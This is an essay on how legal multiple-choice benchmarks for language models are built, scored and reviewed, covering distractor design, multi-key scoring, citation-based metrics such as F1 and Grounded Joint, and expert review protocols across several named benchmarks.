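Each issue has at least three templates. Yang and colleagues banned terms that would reveal a jurisdiction and set rules to exclude items with more than one defensible answer. A model that picks the rule swapped in from another legal system has probably confused the two systems, so wrong answers can help identify the type of error.

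The templates didn't make the single-country questions hard for strong models. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. Those models may know the law, but Yang and colleagues had also kept only items that three other language models answered identically and with acceptable citations. If a distractor fooled even one of those three, the item was redrafted or dropped, so the filter tended to remove the most effective distractors.

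Jung and colleagues found distractors in court rulings. In one of their tasks, a model is given a legal question and some statutes, and must select which further statute it needs, if any. They collected statutes that courts had cited alongside the correct one, and kept those that would lead to a different conclusion. These distractors are realistic, since opposing lawyers often rely on different statutes in the same case. But the method would exclude a distractor like C in the chair item, which reaches the right outcome for a wrong reason.

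### What research on item writing has found

The standard list of rules comes from *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002), which assembled 31 guidelines and checked them against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Agreement among textbooks counted as support, so a rule can be on the list without having been confirmed by an experiment.

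In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005), three judges who didn't know how students had performed checked 219 items from four medical school exams and found that 100 broke standard rules for writing questions. Of these flawed items, 43 had stems that posed no clear question and 30 had negative stems ("Which of the following will NOT occur..."), with six having both faults. The flawed items were harder than the sound ones on three exams, by 4, 7 and 15 percentage points, and equally hard on the fourth. Of 749 exam results, 102 were a pass on the sound items and a fail on the flawed ones, while 30 were the reverse.

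The flawed items covered different material from the sound ones, and some of it may have been harder. An experiment comparing two versions of the same item would be better evidence. Still, Downing's results suggest that bad wording can change who passes and that the usual statistics don't reveal the problem. On three of the four exams, the flawed items gave slightly more consistent scores than the sound ones, after adjustment for the number of items. A flaw that confuses the same people every time can produce consistent scores, so someone has to read the items to find it.

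LexEval's item on the age of criminal responsibility would be flawed by Downing's criteria because its stem doesn't mention criminal responsibility. The stem asks only which statements "about the evolution of the law" are correct.

These rules come from tests of people, and some may matter less for language models. Long stems waste exam time and tire candidates, which isn't a concern for a model that can take in the whole text. The rules against ambiguity still apply fully, because an item with two defensible answers is flawed whoever answers it. The rules against clues probably apply too, since models can also exploit patterns in the options.

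Downing describes the evidence on using "none of the above" as mixed. The University of Minnesota's *How to Write Test Questions* advises against it when candidates must choose the best answer, but accepts it for calculations. The same distinction is useful in law. The keyed answer to a legal question is often the best of four options without being a perfect statement of the rule, so a careful reader could reject it and choose "none". That problem doesn't arise when the answer is exact, such as a filing deadline.

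Options that refer to other options also cause problems when benchmark makers shuffle the answer order. Canaverde and colleagues found 18 such items and had to handle them separately, for example by keeping "all of the above" last.

Jung and colleagues include the option that no additional legal reference is needed in every item of their task on statutes. This option is useful because it tests whether a model can recognise that it has enough law to answer. One version of Qwen3-30B was right on only 32.7% of the items where this was the correct answer, but on 74.8% of those where the prompt contained none of the necessary statutes.

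Lawyers tend to add qualifications to the correct answer until nobody can object to it, which makes it the longest option. An over-careful correct answer for the chair item might include the section number, the definition of a merchant and the rule on consideration. Case and Donahue advise making all options similar in length and complexity. The extra detail can go in the item's written explanation.

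**Number of options.** Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 27 articles found that reducing the number of options from five or four to three had little or no average effect on difficulty or reliability (Rodriguez, 2014). Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, also recommends three, because fourth and fifth options are usually too implausible for anyone to choose. Case and Donahue disagree, citing a study of medical licensing questions in which items with 9 to 23 options gave more reliable scores than items with five.

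The two findings are compatible if what matters is how plausible the wrong options are. A reader who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, compared with 33% for three plausible options. For language models, four good options are better than three, because they lower the chance of a correct guess and exam time isn't a concern. But a writer who can think of only two plausible wrong answers should offer only three options. Long lists may suit tasks where the law provides many plausible alternatives, such as choosing among related criminal charges.

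### When several options are correct

The answer to some legal questions is a list, such as which relatives inherit or which documents a court filing needs. A question can justifiably have several correct options, or keys, when leaving one out would be a real legal mistake. The medical examiners' organisation NBME (2003) requires every option in such a question to be absolutely true or false, whereas a question with a single key needs only one option that is clearly best.

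LexEval's item on proofreading a criminal judgment doesn't meet this standard. The reader learns only that the judgment declares a defendant "guilty of theft". The answer key is A and B, which state that the judgment doesn't specify the punishment. But D, which states that the judgment doesn't mention a right to appeal, is equally true of the text provided.

Writers sometimes avoid multiple keys by turning combinations into single options, such as "I and II, but not III and IV". LEXam's recombined statements are a version of this. Haladyna advises never using the format, and Case and Donahue report that it performs worse than ordinary items. Their own example of the format, on lawyers' fees, shows one reason. The four options are:

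- I and II
- II and III
- I, II and III
- I, II, III and IV

Statement II is in every option, so the reader can take it as true. Only the first option leaves out III, so anyone who knows that III is false can choose it without considering the rest. Offering every possible combination removes these clues, but a reader who misjudges one statement still gets no credit for the question.

Haladyna's alternative is to have the test-taker mark each statement true or false. For benchmarks that keep several keys in one item, the scoring rule makes a large difference. If the key is B and C, three common rules give these scores:

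| Model's answer | Exact match | Share of options judged correctly | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canaverde and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of chosen options that are correct) with recall (the share of correct options that the model chose). It is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In this example, a model that selects every option gets the same score as one that selects one correct option and nothing else, though a lawyer would probably not consider the two answers equally good.

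Exact match, which LexEval uses, is the better headline score for claiming that a model can produce a complete and correct list. Also reporting the share of options judged correctly shows whether failures are near misses, although random guessing gets 50% on that measure. With either score, benchmark makers should tell the model how many answers it may give. The prompts of Canaverde and colleagues specify whether one or several options can be correct. LexEval's published prompts use the same instruction, to "give the correct answer", for single-key and multiple-key items, so a model may stop at one letter because of the unclear format rather than a gap in its legal knowledge.

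## How is the answer tied to statutes and court rulings?

The key to the chair item is D because of section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The legal basis that a benchmark maker records for a key is called its gold authority. Reviewers can use it to verify that the key is right. It can also be the subject of the question, as in items on what a numbered article provides. Some researchers now compare it with the authorities cited in a model's answer.

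One good citation is enough to prove that a question's answer key is correct, but scoring a model's citations fairly requires a list of every authority that a lawyer would accept.

### What a reviewer needs

A usable record for the chair item might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Uniform Commercial Code, as enacted in the District of Columbia |
| Provision | Section 2-205 |
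| Version | The text in force on 1 December 2026 |
| Rule relied on | A merchant's signed promise to hold an offer open binds without payment for the stated time, up to three months |
| Link to the facts | The dealer tried to withdraw after two months |
| Further authority | Official comment: a longer promise still binds for the first three months |

The comment is included because option B treats a longer promise as void. The record should also name the paragraph if the article has more than one. It needs to give the version of the article because legislatures amend and renumber articles.

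An item from Taiwan shows how much a reviewer can depend on the article number. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) collects 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams. In one, a widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. The examinee must work out how much the son who received the study money inherits.

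Under Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code, the gift for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the gift for study does not. The NT$1.5 million shop gift is therefore added to the NT$3 million estate, and the correct answer is half the total, or NT$2.25 million. All 13 models tested got this wrong. Eleven chose NT$1.5 million, which results from either ignoring both gifts or counting both. A reviewer without the text of Article 1173 could easily make the same mistake.

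In the dataset itself, two law students labelled each question only with its statute, such as the Civil Code. These labels are useful for comparing a model's scores across areas of law. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.4% on constitutional law and 78.1% on administrative law. The labels do little to show that the listed answer is correct, because a statute can contain many articles (Taiwan's Civil Code has over 1,200) and the label doesn't identify which one applies.

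Li and colleagues told LexEval's annotators to cite specific articles, clauses or rulings for tasks that need legal support, such as calculating deadlines. Their published examples contain only the question and the answer key. In one, a man sells 0.7 grams of methamphetamine, and the model must pick the applicable article of China's Criminal Law. The printed key is Article 490, but that law ends at Article 452, and drug trafficking comes under Article 347, which is option B. The error may be only in the English paper. A reviewer who had to copy the text of the keyed article into the record would have found the error, because Article 490 does not exist.

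A real, correctly numbered provision can still fail to support the answer. *TUSI* (Karimi, Safayani and Basiri, 2026) describes an Iranian benchmark built partly from lawyers' replies to questions on the internet. Some replies cited articles that were partly irrelevant or insufficient to support the reasoning. An AI agent discarded these replies, and a legal expert checked random samples and sent back corrections until the remaining replies were acceptable. From a pool of about 600,000 questions, 1,999 were kept, each linked to one to three articles. The benchmark's roughly 500 multiple-choice questions come from the Iranian bar exam and have only the name of a law, not a specific article.

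### Why court rulings are harder to record

The record for a ruling needs to include the court, the date, the case reference and the holding, which is the point of law that the court decided. It also needs to show whether later courts have followed, limited or overruled the ruling, and when someone last checked. A reviewer has to search later decisions to find out whether a ruling is still good law, whereas the current text of a statute can be looked up in one place.

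Lawyers can also disagree about what a court decided. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), a benchmark built from 1,000 US court opinions, summarises the Ohio Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Bohlen v. Anadarko*. Landowners wanted to end an oil and gas lease, alleging that the company had missed a minimum annual payment. The court held that the minimum-payment clause did not trigger the lease's termination clause.

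On a narrow reading, the holding concerns the wording of one lease. The summary also gives a broader principle, that a missed payment ends an oil and gas lease only if the lease connects the two. An item writer might cite *Bohlen* as authority for a question about a shop lease. The case would support the keyed answer only if its principle extends to leases in general, and a careful reviewer might not accept that it does. If the item writer states the proposition that the ruling is supposed to support, along with the case name, reviewers can raise this disagreement before the item is published.

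Several rulings can also support the same key. In one LegalCiteBench question, a lawyer in New Jersey represents a passenger in a car that police searched without a warrant, and asks which cases to cite. The reference answer lists the cases that the court cited in the original opinion, and the printed part of that list has 13 entries. Chen, Yin and Zhou scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is also used in LegalBench.PT. The best of 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100.

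That score does not mean that 93% of the citations were false. If a model cites five real and relevant cases, and only one of them is among 13 on the list, its F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 13), or about 0.11. It would get 11 out of 100 for what might be a decent answer. Chen, Yin and Zhou acknowledge that their lists are not the only valid authorities. Their reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into four types:

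- cases that do not exist or that nobody could verify
- real cases with a faulty reference
- real cases that do not answer the question
- real cases that may be relevant but are not on the list

They published no counts, so nobody can tell how much of the low score comes from invented cases.

Asking whether a given case supports a given principle avoids the problem of incomplete lists and suits multiple choice better. LegalCiteBench has such a task, and the models it tested scored between 67 and 96 out of 100. But it draws the wrong cases at random, and some are easy to reject. One question offers a Kansas case about a hospital authority as support for a rule of Utah probate law. The marking is also generous. Accepting a wrong case still earns one point out of five, so a model that accepted every case would score about 60 if half the cases were right. A ruling by the same court on a related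 issue would be harder to reject, as would one whose holding is slightly too narrow.

### Should a benchmark test article numbers?

In LexEval's "legal rule" task, which includes the Article 645 item, the model has to choose the content of an article given its number or a description. Li and colleagues consider this kind of memory a foundation for more advanced abilities.

For LegalBench.PT, by contrast, Canaverde and colleagues deleted questions that tested article numbers. GPT-4o, which turned their exam material into questions, kept producing such items, for example about Article 103, paragraph 2, of the Portuguese constitution. The team also stopped requesting matching questions from short theoretical exercises, because those tended to test article numbers too. One reason for avoiding such questions was that some of them had no date to show which version of an article applied.

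Adding a date to each question would solve that problem. A stronger objection, at least for a benchmark of legal reasoning, is that lawyers can look up article numbers. Someone who knows that a dealer's signed promise binds for three months can find in a minute that the rule is in section 2-205.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues advise against testing memorisation, because legal texts in the training data would inflate the results. One of their tasks gives a model the facts of a criminal case and asks for the applicable provisions and the judgment. Llama-Taiwan-8B, a small model trained on Taiwanese material, had the best citation accuracy at 9.9%, compared with 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored only 44.9%, compared with Claude's 81.0%. Chen, Yeh and colleagues attribute Llama-Taiwan-8B's higher citation accuracy to memorised judgments.

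Testing article numbers can still be worthwhile, because people use chatbots without looking anything up, and a wrong number can send them to the wrong law. But the results from Taiwan suggest that remembering provisions and answering legal questions are different enough to need separate scores, whereas LexEval combines them in its overall average.

### Right answers without the right authority

TW-LegalBench scores citations and exam answers in different tasks, so its scores can't show how often a model gives the right answer but cites the wrong law in the same response. Liao (2026) measured this directly in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*.

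Liao started with 240 four-option questions from Taiwan's bar exams of 2022 and 2025, half on civil law and half on criminal law, and excluded two that were not extracted properly. For each of the other 238, Liao took the correct answer and the governing provision from two commercial solution manuals, then used the official law database to confirm that the provision existed, addressed the issue and was the one most directly applicable to the correct option.

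Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6 Flash each answered every question five times. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention citations, but most responses cited statutes. A program extracted the citations and compared them with the gold provision. One matching citation was enough, even if the response also cited other provisions. If the record named only an article, citing a paragraph of that article also counted.

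The criminal-law results, as percentages of valid responses, were:

| Model | Right answer, gold authority cited | Right answer, not cited | Wrong answer, gold authority cited | Wrong answer, not cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only Gemma's accuracy of 64.0%, the sum of its first two figures. Two thirds of those correct responses lacked the gold authority. Across the four models, 24.0 to 42.4% of responses had the right answer without the gold authority, and 15.2 to 21.7% had the gold authority but the wrong answer. In civil law, the corresponding ranges were 32.7 to 63.1% and 2.7 to 12.1%.

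Some correct responses that did not cite the gold authority cited no law at all, but correct responses that cited only other provisions still made up 18.0 to 41.0% of the total, depending on the model and field. When a response cited the gold provision but gave the wrong answer, the model may have misapplied the provision or included it among several guesses. Most responses that cited the gold provision also cited others.

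Lucky guesses explain part of the mismatch for the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini answered 37.1% of civil-law questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected by chance. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 21 of those 37.1 points would be luck. Correct answers that lacked the gold authority made up 32.7 points. For Gemma in criminal law, they made up 42.4 points, and luck would account for only about 12 of them.

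Liao then tested whether the citations had much to do with the choice of answer. For the civil-law questions, one version of the prompt added a sentence telling the model it could reason without naming the article number if it was unsure of the exact number.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Responses citing an article, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 71.3% → 71.5% | 70.7% → 5.3% |
| Llama | 42.5% → 42.5% | 79.5% → 5.1% |
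| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1% → 38.0% | 89.7% → 4.9% |
| Qwen | 74.7% → 72.4% | 96.4% → 57.3% |

Three of the models almost stopped citing articles, and their accuracy barely changed. Most of their responses still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". So the article numbers had probably contributed little to the answers, although Liao claims only that citations and answers can change separately, not that separate processes inside the model produce them. GPT-4o-mini's citations seem especially unlikely to have contributed, because when Liao asked it to recite the civil-law provisions, its responses expressed uncertainty about every one.

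LegalCiteBench includes a similar experiment with a stronger instruction, which told models not to guess at citations. The share of failed responses that still named specific authorities fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but hardly changed for Mistral-7B. None of the three models got better at finding the right cases.

Liao's study has two main limits. None of the four models was a frontier model, so the rates may be lower for the best current systems. The study also recorded only one provision per question, so a response that relied on a different but acceptable article counted as a miss.

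### Scoring the answer and the citations together

CrossLex, the comparison of China, California and Germany by Yang and colleagues, provides results for newer models. Each item has a gold answer and a set of gold citations. Yang and colleagues combine them in a score called Grounded Joint:

GJ = (1/N) × Σ (cₙ × F1ₙ)

N is the number of items. For item n, cₙ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and F1ₙ is the F1 score of the model's citations against the gold set. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however good its citations. Here is a made-up test of four items:

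| Item | Answer | Citations | F1 | Contribution to GJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Exactly the gold set | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | One of two gold provisions, plus one other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Right | No gold provision | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Exactly the gold set | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy is 75%, the average citation F1 is 62.5%, and Grounded Joint is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%.

On questions about a single jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 had 99.6% accuracy but a citation F1 of only 60.0. Other strong models had a similar gap:

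| Model | Accuracy | Citation F1 | Grounded Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 60.6 | 59.1 |

These models have nearly the same accuracy, but their citation scores differ by more than 20 points. Gemini has the highest accuracy but the lowest citation score. On questions that required the correct conclusions for all three jurisdictions, GPT-5.6's citation F1 fell to 39.3, although its accuracy was still 98.1%.

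A model could get an F1 of about 60 by citing the right provision every time and adding one or two more. If the gold set has one provision, citing it along with one other gives an F1 of 67, and citing it with two others gives 50. An F1 of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the citations were wrong. Some of the extra citations might be useful, such as the code's definition of a merchant in an answer to the chair item. Publishing precision and recall separately would show whether models missed the gold provisions or cited too much.

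### Missing ability or an incomplete list?

A missed citation can mean that the model didn't know the governing law, or that the benchmark maker left an acceptable authority off the list. The published results contain evidence for both.

Invented provisions are the clearest failures, because no correct list could include them. In TW-LegalBench's case task, 24.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's results were statutes that don't exist. Another 70.2% were real statutes that the scoring program counted as inapplicable. These are harder to interpret, because the program compared them with the provisions in the court's own judgment, which may not include every provision a lawyer could reasonably cite.

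Inconsistent citations also point to missing knowledge. For one of Liao's questions, the gold authority is Article 1146 of Taiwan's Civil Code. Gemma chose the right option in all five runs but never cited that article. It cited three other provisions each time, and in seven of the ten pairs of runs, the two runs had no provision in common. If Gemma had relied on a valid alternative, it would probably have cited that provision more consistently.

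In a separate test, Liao removed the options and asked for up to three provisions that governed the facts. Qwen named the gold provision for 50 of 118 civil-law questions. On those questions, 23.3% of its correct answers in the main test lacked the gold authority, compared with 64.1% on the rest. This is consistent with Qwen missing citations when it can't recall the law, but incomplete lists of gold provisions could produce the same pattern, because a question with several acceptable provisions would tend to cause misses in both tests.

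The evidence of a scoring problem is stronger for CrossLex. Every item had to pass a consistency check that used three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and covered both answers and citations. Legal reviewers then checked that the gold citation directly supported the answer. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later version, had a citation F1 of only 46.1 on the test items. It seems most likely that F1 against the gold set is stricter than the consistency check, and that many of the lost points come from citing extra or alternative provisions. The later version may instead have become worse at citing or reacted to a different prompt.

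Training can also improve citation scores without improving legal ability much. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on part of CrossLex, which substantially raised the models' citation scores on the test part. The two parts had different facts but could share legal issues, and CrossLex records specific authorities for each issue. The models may have learned either more law or which authorities CrossLex lists for each issue. Giving models retrieved legal texts, which doesn't teach them which authorities CrossLex lists, improved Grounded Joint only a little.

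Lawyers could best separate the two explanations by reviewing a sample of missed citations, sorting them into categories like the four in LegalCiteBench, and publishing the counts. They could then add the acceptable authorities to the record and score the models again. Dividing each record into required and optional authorities would also help. For the chair item, section 2-205 would be required, and the official comment and the definition of a merchant would be optional. The benchmark maker could then report how often a model cites the required provision and, separately, how many of its citations are neither required nor optional. A model that cited section 2-205 and the definition would get full marks on both measures, but its F1 against section 2-205 alone would be 0.67.

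## Who writes and reviews the questions, and what does each round catch?

Recording the statute that supports an answer protects against a wrong key only if someone checks the item against the statute. Benchmark makers usually give this job to a second lawyer, who also looks for missing facts and for distractors that are actually correct. The number of remaining errors depends partly on how many people review each item, but at least as much on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes as the writer.

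### How LexEval's experts worked

Li and colleagues had no existing data for ten of LexEval's 23 tasks, so they hired 18 Chinese legal experts, nine men and nine women, to write them. All 18 had passed the national examination that qualifies people to practise law in China. The process went roughly like this:

1. The experts signed a legal agreement, spent several hours learning about their tasks and received examples of the format.
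2. Each expert wrote 100 trial questions with answers.
3. Reviewers with doctorates in law, called gold annotators, checked the trial questions. Only experts with an approval rate of 90% could continue.
4. Those experts wrote the real questions, and the gold annotators inspected all of them.
5. The team removed questions that were too simple and paid $0.70 for each approved question.

Li and colleagues also checked every question themselves in several rounds. They work in a computer science department, so their checks were probably better at catching formatting problems and obvious mistakes than legal errors.

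A trial of 100 questions is good at separating stronger experts from weaker ones. An expert whose questions deserve approval 95% of the time has about a 99% chance of getting at least 90 approved, while one at 85% has about a 10% chance. *CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author and tests the drafting of court documents, kept the 90% rule but cut the trial to five tasks, so an expert must get all five approved. The stronger expert would then pass 77% of the time and the weaker one 44%, a much smaller gap than with 100 questions.

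Even with 100 questions, an expert could start the real work while one in ten of their drafts failed review, so the later inspection by gold annotators mattered a lot.

Li and colleagues give no test for "too simple", so the removal of easy questions is harder to assess. One published question asks which act violates someone's privacy. The options are exposing a thief, reporting corruption, a doctor disclosing patients' conditions without authorisation, and telling a teacher that a classmate cheated. Most adults could answer this without legal training. Removing easy questions also lowers every model's score, so a low score partly reflects how strictly the team filtered.

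### The eight guidelines

The annotation guidelines in LexEval cover eight subjects:

- **Understanding:** study the legal question, its context and its concepts before starting.
- **Balance:** spread items evenly over areas of law and types of case.
- **Terminology:** use standard legal terms consistently.
- **Legal sources:** cite accurate, current provisions or rulings where a task needs them.
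- **Doubts:** consult official documents, legal texts and glossaries, and talk to other legal experts.
- **Review:** have senior annotators cross-check the work regularly, correct simple or wrong items, and verify each one in several rounds. When annotators disagree, they discuss the item until they reach a consensus and record the reasons.
- **Feedback:** let annotators suggest improvements to the guidelines.
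- **Ethics:** work impartially and avoid conflicts of interest.

This advice is sensible, but it would fit almost any annotation project. It doesn't cover how to write a distractor, or whether a reviewer should answer an item before looking at the key. Talking to other experts, as it suggests, helps a writer who is unsure, but if those experts later review the item, they are no longer independent.

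Li and colleagues don't report the number of gold annotators, how often reviewers agreed, or how many questions the gold annotators rejected, and they don't publish the recorded reasons. Without a rejection rate, readers can't tell whether the gold annotators found many faults or approved nearly everything.

The team paid $4,375 for 6,250 questions, but the ten expert-written tasks contain only 6,050. The other 200 may have been removed as too simple, though that is a guess. It is also unclear whether the trial questions went into the benchmark. If all 18 experts wrote 100 each and the approved ones were included, they could make up more than a quarter of the expert-written part.

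### How other legal benchmarks organise review

Experts wrote multiple-choice items for only one of the five benchmarks below, LexEval, and even there 1,250 of the 6,050 questions ask for a judicial analysis or a translation. The other protocols are still useful for comparison.

| Benchmark | What the experts worked on | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| LexEval | Multiple-choice items, judicial analyses and translations | Reviewers with law doctorates, then the research team |
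| CaseGen | Descriptions of the evidence in 500 court cases | A language model, then legal experts |
| MSLR | Step-by-step breakdowns of official decisions | A second annotator working independently, and a third who settled differences |
| PLawBench | Open questions with reference answers | A second expert, then senior experts for disputes, then professors for a sample |
| LegalAgentBench | Answers to tasks that require search tools | Annotators who produced each answer again, then senior annotators |

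Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, built the MSLR dataset from Chinese decisions on insider trading. Graduate students trained for two weeks, then had to reach 95% agreement with a professor on 50 trial cases. Two people annotated each decision separately, and a third reviewed the differences. Over more than 900 decisions, the annotators' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

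This arrangement suits MSLR because both annotators extract information from the same official text. Two lawyers who each write a multiple-choice item will produce different items, which can't be compared in this way. The nearest equivalent is for one lawyer to write the item and two others to answer it separately.

PLawBench consists of 850 open questions based on realistic legal work, such as a client's confused account of a dispute. To build it, Shi, Liu and colleagues (*PLAWBENCH*, 2026) recruited 39 experts from law firms and doctoral programmes. The 17 whose work best matched the researchers' requirements and "logical frameworks" became senior annotators. One expert drafted each case and its reference answer, a second reviewed it "blind", and senior experts decided any remaining disputes. The reviewer checked the draft for logical inconsistencies, so "blind" probably means that the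 reviewer saw the answer but not the drafter's name.

Professors from two universities then audited a random 20% of the PLawBench cases. Shi and colleagues call the results positive but don't say how many faults the audit found. Even if it found none, some could remain. If 13 of the 850 questions were faulty, a random 20% sample would include none of them about 5% of the time.

*LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses checks that are closer to redoing the work. A program generated the answers to most of the 300 tasks by looking up facts in databases. Annotators then had to run the lookups themselves and see whether they got the same result. For a legal multiple-choice item, a reviewer could similarly work out a deadline from the statute before looking at the answer key. The review guidelines are otherwise very similar to those of LexEval, which has the same lead author.

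### Five rounds for a multiple-choice item

One reviewer who receives a finished item and the question "Is this all right?" has to look for many kinds of fault at once. Separate rounds make it more likely that somebody will look for each kind. A reasonable sequence would be:

| Round | What the reviewer does | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind answer | Answers from the stem and options, without the key | Wrong keys, missing facts, two defensible answers | Legal mistakes that the reviewer shares with the writer |
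| Source check | Reads the cited law as it stood on the item's date | Authorities that don't exist, are out of date or don't support the key | Other authorities that point to a different answer |
| Attack on the distractors | Argues for each wrong option, then tries to guess the key from the options alone | Distractors that are correct, absurd options, clues | A misreading of the law behind the key |
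| Language edit | Checks terms, grammar and the length of the options | Ambiguity, inconsistent terms, clues in the wording | Most legal errors |
| Final audit | New reviewers repeat the checks on a random sample of finished items | Faults that editing or file conversion introduced | Most faults outside the sample |

Reviewers must answer the question blind first because they can't do so once they have seen the key. The language edit comes before the audit so that the audit can catch small edits that break an item. For example, shortening "furniture dealer" to "seller" in the chair item would make the sentence read better but also make a distractor defensible.

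LexEval's published examples include faults that these rounds should catch. A reviewer who argued for every wrong option in the item on proofreading a judgment would find that one of them is also correct, and a reviewer who checked sources would find that the methamphetamine item cites an article that doesn't exist. That item came from an older dataset, but according to Li and colleagues, legal experts reviewed all the questions in its task. Unless the error is only in the English paper, the experts missed it.

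The final audit also lets the benchmark maker estimate how many faulty items remain, which the faults found and fixed in earlier rounds don't show. If auditors find 6 faulty items in a random sample of 200, the benchmark maker can report that roughly 3% of the finished items are faulty, with a margin of error of a few percentage points.

### Why the reviewer should answer first

A reviewer who sees the answer key only has to decide whether the given answer is acceptable, which is easier than working out the answer independently. Lawyers are also good at finding arguments for a conclusion they are given.

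Reviewers who know the key may also fill in missing facts without noticing. The first draft of the chair item didn't say whether the seller was a dealer. A reviewer who knew the key was "There is no contract" could picture a private seller and approve the item. Someone who had to choose an answer would be more likely to notice that it depends on whether the seller is a dealer.

Approving an item also takes a few seconds, while objecting means writing down a reason and perhaps arguing with a colleague. Most of this difference disappears if reviewers answer the question without seeing the answer key, because they must choose an option either way and any mismatch shows up automatically.

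The best-known model for this kind of review is GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of difficult science questions by Rein and colleagues. An expert in the writer's field answered each question and gave feedback, and the writer could revise the question before a second expert answered it. The experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. If a blind reviewer disagrees with the key, that is therefore a reason to recheck the question, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong.

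These extra checks are the main drawback of blind answering. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong key, and a reviewer knows the right answer 85% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The reviewer will disagree with about 47 of the 50 wrong keys, but also with about 143 of the 950 correct ones. Someone must then check 190 items to find 47 real errors. A reviewer who is right only 65% of the time would disagree with about 44 of the wrong keys and about 333 of the correct ones.

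Real mistakes are less random than this. A reviewer may well make the same legal error as the writer and choose the same wrong option. The true number of missed errors would then be higher.

None of the five legal benchmark teams compared blind review with open review, so their results don't show how large the difference is. A benchmark maker could measure it with a fairly small experiment by putting wrong answer keys into 100 finished items and showing the keys to only half of the reviewers.

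### How many faults remain after review?

How much an extra reviewer helps depends on whether the reviewers miss different faults. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty, about the rate allowed in the LexEval trial, and each reviewer catches 70% of the faults. One review leaves 3% of the items faulty (10% × 0.3). A second, independent review reduces that to 0.9% (3% × 0.3).

Now suppose a fifth of the faults come from misconceptions that every reviewer shares. No review catches those, so 2% of the items stay faulty. Two reviews reduce the other 8% to 8% × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.72%. The total is about 2.7%, three times as high as before.

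| Number of reviews | Faulty items left if reviewers miss different faults | Faulty items left if a fifth of faults are shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The share of questions still faulty after k reviews is d × (m + (1 − m)(1 − c)^k), where d is the share of faulty drafts, m is the share of faults that are shared misconceptions, and c is the share of ordinary faults that a reviewer catches. Experts wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions for LexEval, so a remaining share of 0.9% would mean about 43 faulty questions, and 2.7% would mean about 131. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody can check them against LexEval without its rejection rates.

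After two reviews, a third of the same kind hardly helps with shared misconceptions, but a different kind of check can do more. If a source check caught half of the shared misconceptions and nothing else, it would lower the 2.7% to 1.7%, while a third reviewer working from memory would lower it to 2.2%. A source check would matter for items like the inheritance question from Taiwan that all 13 models got wrong.

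Some protocols probably make shared misconceptions more common. For PLawBench, for example, researchers chose senior annotators because they agreed with the researchers' approach. Such annotators will apply the rules more consistently, but they may also be less likely to notice when the approach is wrong. Reviewers from another university, or practicing lawyers instead of academics, would add some independence.

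Benchmark makers can estimate what share of faults reviewers catch by planting known faults among the drafts. If reviewers find 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, give or take about 13 points. The planted faults should include some subtle legal errors, because an estimate based only on obvious slips would be too high.

### Drafting committees and trial questions

Bar examiners use more people than most benchmark makers, and they also try out questions on candidates. *MBE Test Development*, an article in NCBE's magazine *The Bar Examiner*, describes the process for the Multistate Bar Examination, the 200-question multiple-choice test that the NextGen exam is replacing. A drafting committee and a test editor work on each question. Then two outsiders, one practitioner and one law professor for each subject, review it and send written comments, and any concerns go back to the committee.

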